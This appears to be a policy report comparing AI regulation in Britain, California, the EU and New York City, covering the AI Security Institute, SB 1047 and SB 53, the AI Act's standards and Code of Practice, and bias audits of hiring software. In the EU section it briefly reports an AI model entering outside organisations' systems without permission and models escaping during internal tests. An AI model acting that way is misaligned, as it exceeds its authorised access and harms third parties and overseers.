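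After three years of study, the government had therefore learned a great deal about what models can do and how their safeguards fail, but not how to make a very capable model safe. The institute was now warning that researchers might not work this out in time. Anyone who still wanted to wait for full understanding before regulating would have to explain why another three years of study would achieve more.

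Much of what the institute learned also stayed out of public view. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Legislators were supposed to benefit from the research, but they could find the institute hard to reach. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that he had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

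### Why there is still no AI law

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and at first promised to legislate. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, records in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* that ministers agreed AI needed its own legislation. They said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and would put the institute on a statutory footing. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that in March 2025 the minister Feryal Clark said the government was still "clear in its ambition" to bring forward a law.

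By July the emphasis had changed. When an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers, Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under this approach, each sector's existing regulator handles AI there, so a medical regulator deals with diagnostic software. Her successor on the subject, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the position in April 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

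Regulation at the point of use suits a product with a known purpose, but it doesn't cover a model that causes damage before it has any users, which is roughly what happened in that summer's breach of Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the breach in September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what duties companies had to report such incidents.

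A second committee answered much the same questions in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and listed ten gaps in the law. The MPs praised the institute's work, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models or disclosure of incidents, and that nothing obliges a company to act when its safety assessment differs from the state's.

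Few of those gaps come from a lack of scientific knowledge. Disclosure or access rules would be enough to close several of them, such as the lack of incident reporting and the institute's lack of a right to see models. Requiring proof of safety before release would be harder, because nobody yet knows what would count as proof. The first gap on the committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable risk. The MPs want the government to settle that definition and be accountable to Parliament for it.

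Burnham responded to the institute's letter with four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact based on them, though he accepted that the world couldn't wait until the leaders meet that November. Domestic legislation is to follow the international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

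On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. Constantin reports his reasons as being that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counterproductive. Officials also feared that the institute would lose its early access to American systems if a regulator were created. Only days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

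These are serious worries for a country whose most important AI suppliers are foreign. A developer facing a burdensome approval process might well delay its British release. But these worries apply mainly to strict rules. The same companies must already report certain incidents under California's SB 53 and still operate there, so a similar British duty would be unlikely to drive them away. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The absence of a law also did not protect the institute's access in September.

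Reynolds's argument also differs from Sunak's. In 2023 the government said it knew too little to legislate. In 2026 it had an institute that could describe the risks in some detail, but ministers declined to legislate because of foreign companies, American policy and competition between the United States and China. Better tests won't remove any of these obstacles. The institute's success has added another, because officials now fear that regulation would destroy the voluntary access that was meant to prepare the way for it.

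### Influence abroad and delay at home

The institute's supporters can point to its influence outside Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several of them use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. The institute also plans to publish details of new international technical standards for the G20 to discuss. Its warnings appear to have influenced the prime minister as well. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a major shift in Burnham's tone, although a suspected AI-assisted attack on the welfare ministry the week before probably contributed.

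Khan concludes that "principles are not laws", and he is right so far in the narrow sense that study has not led to regulation in Britain. The government promised binding rules after the institute had begun work, then dropped the promise as the institute's findings became more alarming. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and even which risks they should address.

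This doesn't mean Britain should have passed a comprehensive law in 2023. Such a law would probably have been written with chatbots in mind and might have suited autonomous agents badly. Companies might also have been less open with a regulator than they were with researchers who couldn't punish them. Both points are arguments against detailed safety standards, but they are much weaker arguments against a short statute giving the institute the right to examine a model before its release in Britain.

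## California: a veto, an expert report and then a law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also declined at first to regulate frontier AI and asked for more study. He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, received an expert report the following June, and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the legislature's own papers explain many of the differences between them.

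### What SB 1047 would have required

*SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely before training it, and would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm before releasing it. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

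The vetoed bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters such as mass casualties (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). This kind of duty partly avoids the problem of regulating in ignorance, because legislators don't have to list the right precautions. Instead, a court decides afterwards whether the developer's precautions were sensible. But the court then needs some agreed view of what a sensible developer would have done, and in 2024 there was little agreement.

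Each developer would also have had to hire a third party to audit its compliance with the bill. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards. These audits would have been stricter than ones that only check a company against its own promises, because the bill itself required safeguards.

The vetoed bill would have let the state attorney general hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

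### Newsom's reasons

Only some of the objections in Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) were about evidence. He thought small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so the law might give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

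Newsom then set a condition for any future law. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, apparently meaning a study of how their capabilities were developing. He didn't say what such a study would have to find before he would sign a bill. Rishi Sunak had left the same question open in Britain a year earlier. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

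In a press release on the California State Senate's website, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point about the inconsistency. More research could show whether small models were becoming dangerous, but not whether a state should regulate AI models or the ways people use them.

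Newsom's pause had one advantage over Britain's. He gave named people the job of helping the state develop an effective approach to AI, including suitable guardrails, and their report gave legislators something to act on.

### What the experts counted as evidence

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the working group. Cuéllar had co-written the 2023 proposal for an international AI panel. One of the two lead writers was Rishi Bommasani. Casper and colleagues had criticised his earlier call for a high standard of evidence. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. It published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June and took no position on any particular bill.

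The science of testing AI was too immature to rely only on harm that had already happened, so Bommasani and colleagues also counted historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and attempts to make models misbehave as evidence. They pointed out that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Newsom had asked for evidence before regulation, but his experts, like Casper and colleagues, recommended laws that would produce the missing evidence.

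The experts also reported that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. But the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a paper for a hearing in May, still called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic.

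### Trust but verify

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The state should rely on developers' knowledge of their own models, but outsiders should be able to check developers' claims. The group supported this with three historical comparisons.

The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a Cornell student released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, which compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the network became commercial, and by then they were very hard to remove. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, and the expert group concluded from it that the chance to build in safety doesn't last.

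The tobacco comparison was about disclosure. Strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and cigarette makers' own research confirmed the harm, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single mild line on the packet. Energy companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The group thought that independent risk assessment could have given governments this information much earlier.

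These two industries give good reason to make companies disclose what they know. But an AI developer may not know what its model will do, in which case disclosure would show only that. The group cited this as a reason for third-party assessment, which can find things the developer missed. It also said that outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied than a company's staff, and have no commercial ties to the company.

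Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already published far more about safety than tobacco companies ever had. Others noticed that its examples were mostly policy successes. The second criticism is more serious, because the argument for understanding AI before regulating it depends on rules that missed their target or did damage, and a fair test of that argument would have included some of these.

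The group recommended that developers disclose how much time and access they gave outside testers, whether they paid them, and whether they restricted what the testers could publish. It also recommended legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because many companies' terms of service prohibit such work.

The group advised legislators to base any threshold on a measure that fits the rule's purpose, and to make that measure easy to change. It warned against general measures of a company's size, since a small firm can build an influential and risky model, as China's DeepSeek had shown. Computing power might serve as an easy first filter, but not as the only test.

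### The three texts side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Thresholds that fit the rule's purpose; computing power only as a first filter | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety duties | Safeguards, a shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | No specific standard | Compliance with the developer's own published safety framework |
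| Disclosure | Redacted records for the public, full records for the attorney general on request | Public information on training data, safety, security, testing and effects in use | A public framework and a report on each new model; confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | To the state's emergency office within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
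| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Possible protection for contractors, and for reports of dangers that break no law | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Audits | Third-party compliance audits | Third-party assessment and legal protection for researchers | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if a model caused harm or an imminent threat | No specific proposal | Up to $1 million per violation |

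SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its shutdown requirement. The veto is a more likely reason than the working group's report, since Wiener needed Newsom's signature this time. The working group didn't assess SB 1047, so it had not found that either provision was a mistake.

### How the audit duty disappeared

In July 2025 the committee's staff noted that SB 53 lacked the independent checks the experts had recommended, and Wiener agreed to add annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), acknowledges that there were few qualified auditors and no settled standards. The audits were therefore to begin only in 2030, giving an auditing industry four years to develop.

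Legislators had removed the audit duty by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns" and cites no new finding about auditors. The shortage of auditors was a good reason to delay the duty, but the July version already included a delay, so the removal looks like a political concession. Legislators addressed the supply of qualified verifiers in separate bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Illinois has since passed its own audit duty.

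A less noticeable cut concerned outside testing. The July bill would have made developers publish how much access they gave third-party evaluators before release, whether those evaluators were independent, and what limits they placed on the evaluators' work or on what they could reveal. This closely followed the experts' advice. The September version requires developers to disclose only the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can now report that an outside firm tested its model without disclosing that the firm had only two days to do it and was bound by a confidentiality agreement.

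The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester or auditor who reports a danger isn't covered. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Three industry groups still called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

### Changes with some support in the evidence

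The narrower definition of a reportable incident is harder to classify. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, and any loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage. Under the final law, they must report either kind of event only if it kills or injures someone or amounts to a catastrophe. The final law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but the July version might have, if damage to another company's systems counted as property damage. The working group had recommended starting with a narrow definition, because a flood of trivial reports can hide the important ones, but it had also recommended reviewing the definition regularly. SB 53 requires an annual review of which models and developers it covers, but not of which incidents must be reported.

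The revenue threshold has less support. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered models based on their cost, and his experts had warned against general measures of company size. SB 53 relies on computing power and annual revenue, and its opponents quoted that warning to the legislature. A crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light, and small companies may struggle to produce the reports. But Newsom still signed a bill with much the same defect he had criticised a year earlier.

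Some late changes strengthened the bill. Legislators lowered the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. They also gave frontier developers below the revenue threshold some basic duties, including incident reporting.

### What the law has produced so far

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports. Anthropic told legislators that it and several competitors already published similar documents, so their publication is weak evidence of the law's effect. But a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework or making misleading claims about it. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

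Much of the other information goes only to officials. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, anonymized and aggregated, are due in January 2027. Until then, the public will have no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

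Enforcement depends on the attorney general, who can seek penalties in court but has no auditor's report to work from. The state will usually need a report from an employee, an incident that reveals the failure, or a contradiction in the company's own documents to show that a developer broke its framework. If a developer skips a promised test without disclosing it, the state might never find out.

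### Whether the year of study improved the law

The first argument for the pause is that SB 1047 barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, when nobody could reliably measure that risk. SB 53 requires information that companies can provide, and this may help the state write a better standard later. The working group also drew attention to models that companies use internally before release, and the law now requires reports on these.

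The experts' report also helped politically. Both sides cited it, and Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, praising its disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

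The case against waiting is that most of the changes made that year were removals, and the research didn't recommend most of them. SB 1047 already contained disclosure rules, incident reports and whistleblower protections, the provisions that require the least scientific understanding. Newsom could have asked for a bill limited to these in 2024. The experts then recommended third-party assessment, legal protection for researchers and openness about the terms of outside tests, but the final law contains almost none of this. By July 2025, New York's legislature had the same evidence available and had passed a bill with 72-hour incident reporting and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

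The critics are right about the contents of the law. Research supports the decision to begin with disclosure, but bargaining in the last two months removed the audit duty and reduced the fines. It is unknown whether Newsom would have signed the July version. If he would have vetoed it, the concessions gave California a law a year or more earlier; otherwise, the state gave up independent checks for very little.

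## The European Union: binding rules before finished standards

Unlike Britain and California, the European Union set companies' duties in law while committees were still writing the technical standards that would explain them. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but doesn't say what level is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants. A standard is supposed to specify that level, or at least a method for finding it.

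European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials check each standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow a listed standard, but if they do, regulators must presume that they comply with the part of the Act it covers.

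The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities.

### High-risk uses and who assesses them

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems used in eight listed areas, including biometrics, education, hiring and policing. The second is systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

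For seven of the eight listed areas, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", so a company that sells hiring software, for example, will assess its own product with no outsider involved. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has approved. But a provider of these systems can still choose to assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. It must go to a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has followed only part of them. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside examination of biometric systems.

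AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product's sector. In some sectors, a manufacturer can avoid outside assessment by following standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that manufacturers keep this option if they also follow standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

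The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of qualified auditors could therefore keep self-assessment in place even where it works badly.

A provider can normally choose its notified body, much as AI developers choose their reviewers. The 2026 amendment changes this for systems under the direct supervision of the AI Office, a part of the Commission. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of them needs an outside assessment, the Commission chooses the notified body and can withdraw the assignment if the body does the work badly. The provider still pays the body directly. The change will affect few systems, because the AI Office's remit over such systems excludes regulated products and most other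 high-risk uses don't need an outside assessor.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The requirement for outside evaluation comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), not from the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the code, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs.

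The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the company has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that a signatory must demonstrate that an exception applies.

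The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. The first is more worrying because it compares models partly by benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores may not be similarly safe. The first draft was broader. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, it promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester.

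The Code is stronger on access. Companies must give evaluators "adequate" access, and the examples include a model's activations, its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output), its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would be a large improvement on the usual black-box access. The version with few safeguards is especially useful because evaluators can see what someone might get from the model after defeating its protections. But these are only examples, so a company, which also appoints the evaluator, could argue that less access is adequate for a particular test.

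The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

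Adam Leon Smith, who took part in the work and chairs a standards group called the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay partly to the size of the task and the need for agreement in a very large and varied committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in any existing international standard. This last reason supports the understanding-first argument, since the law required things that experts had not yet worked out how to specify. But hundreds of experts were also arguing about working methods and who could participate, and better AI science would not have settled those disputes.

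In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted a faster procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls it "exceptional and temporary". If a draft does well in a public consultation, the bodies publish it without the usual formal vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to follow a standard before the bodies have answered known objections to it.

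The first standard, EN 18286, followed in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise quality management, so it covers the company's procedures more than its product. A hiring-software company can use it to decide who must approve a new version, but not how accurate that version should be. The European Parliament's briefing reported in October that the other high-risk standards were still under development.

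The way the committees work has also drawn criticism. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards organisations are more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the committees are in effect deciding what some of the vaguer words in the legislation mean.

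As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed companies to the Code instead, but the European Parliament's researchers note that following the Code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following standards would.

### What the omnibus postponed

By late 2025 the high-risk rules were due in less than a year and none of the standards were ready. The Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules for the listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and the product rules twelve months after. Both sets of rules also had a latest possible start date, which would have applied even without that confirmation.

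Legislators kept the two latest dates and dropped the link to the standards. The amendment became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first group of high-risk rules would have applied. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. They also prevent anyone from postponing the rules by working slowly on a standard, as opponents of the Act might have done under the original proposal.

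The timetable as of December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
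| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects after 2027, because the high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. The omnibus extended this exemption to another 16 months of products. Software changes often, so many products may lose the exemption fairly soon, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

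Late standards were only one of the reasons the European Parliament and Council gave for the postponement. Official guidance and national authorities were late too. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission had missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk. Most member states also missed the deadline for telling the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance was, which doesn't require understanding how a neural network works. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that only eight had done so by March, seven months after the deadline.

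### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model and order changes. Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, it does not need a company's consent to test a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

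The law limits when the AI Office can test a model. According to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, the Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It may then evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

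The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to carry out evaluations on its behalf. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These experts would be more independent than evaluators under the Code, since a public authority would choose them and the developer could not replace them. The Commission has adopted detailed rules for these evaluations.

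So far, the reported enforcement has consisted of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others copyright and transparency.

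OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about two of that summer's security incidents, the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A practical advantage of having a law in place is that officials could demand more when the first answers were inadequate.

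But the requests also exposed a possible gap. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because it regulates models that companies place on the European market, whereas some of the models involved escaped during internal tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports wider doubts about how far the AI Office's powers extend. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, as 高 reports.

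The Commission's public statements have been firmer. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since most of the high-risk rules were more than a year away.

Recalling a model would also require evidence, and the AI Office has few people to collect it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before they became responsible for supervising every general-purpose model on the European market. The omnibus requires the Commission to provide adequate resources, but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement.

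The omnibus also gave the AI Office inspection powers over the systems it supervises directly, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Officials can copy records and question staff, but they may enter only premises in the EU. The largest American developers keep much of their staff and records elsewhere.

### Did the rules come too early?

Supporters of waiting can point out that legislators had to amend the AI Act days before a major part of it was due to take effect. They had wrongly assumed that committees could specify novel requirements in about two years. Some companies had already spent money preparing for the August 2026 deadline, and its postponement gave those that had done nothing another 16 months. The Commission's 2021 proposal also missed the importance of general-purpose models, and legislators had to add a chapter on them during the negotiations.

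The opposite reading is that the standards exist only because the law demanded them. This is convincing for EN 18286, whose full title includes the phrase "EU AI Act regulatory purposes". The standards bodies also attributed their faster procedure to urgent demand created by the Act. Without a date in the law, a committee that disagreed about its own working methods would have had little reason to finish.

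The argument is weaker for outside evaluators. METR and the British institute were testing models before the Code existed, so the EU didn't create outside evaluation, though it may have changed what evaluators and developers do. In August 2025 METR published a free template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), and it had based an earlier version on a draft of the Code. The Code also gives evaluators a text to cite when a signatory offers them too little access. Only published details of actual evaluations would show whether this has worked.

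The rules for general-purpose AI are better evidence against waiting than the high-risk rules. The general-purpose duties began on time without harmonised standards, because independent experts wrote a code that companies could use in the meantime. But the Code is vague, since it leaves much to a company's judgement of what is adequate or similarly safe. The late start of the high-risk rules was partly an administrative failure, because they could have had a similar temporary guide, and the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications where standards are missing.

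The European experience supports a limited version of the understanding-first argument, which is that legislators should be careful about fixing a start date for rules that companies can't follow until someone writes the standards. It doesn't show that legislators should have waited to pass the law, because the law prompted the work on standards. The new date of 2 December 2027 applies whether or not the remaining standards are finished. If they aren't, and the Commission has issued no specifications, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body, while companies selling hiring software will have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means.

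## New York City: mandatory audits of hiring software

Unlike the European Union, New York City requires employers that use hiring software to make sure an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city enacted this requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers much simpler products than frontier models, but researchers have studied it more closely than any other AI audit requirement.

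### What the law requires

Local Law 144 covers software that assesses candidates for jobs or promotions in the city, including software that only decides who gets an interview. It applies only if the software uses machine learning or a similar method and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) defines that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview and a work sample doesn't need an audit.

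An auditor counts as independent if she can judge impartially, has never helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and neither works for nor has a significant financial interest in the employer or vendor. According to the same department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer can choose and pay its own auditor, and it publishes the results itself.

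The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and their results. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the software, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

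### The impact ratio

The audit must compare how often the software selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Suppose it selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.18, and the impact ratio for women is their rate divided by that of the most selected group:

0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6.

The software therefore selected women at 60% of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The software would have had to select 24 women to reach 0.8.

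Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing score. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rule includes an example in which software scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The example includes 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median.

A ratio of 0.6 doesn't explain the gap. The software might penalise career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience. The ratio would also be 0.6 if the software had selected five men and three women, and selecting two more women would then have closed the gap. Even with 30 men and 18 women selected, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in twenty samples if the software treated men and women alike. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't show whether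 a human recruiter would have been fairer.

When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published audit would show a ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the sexes. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33.

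### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

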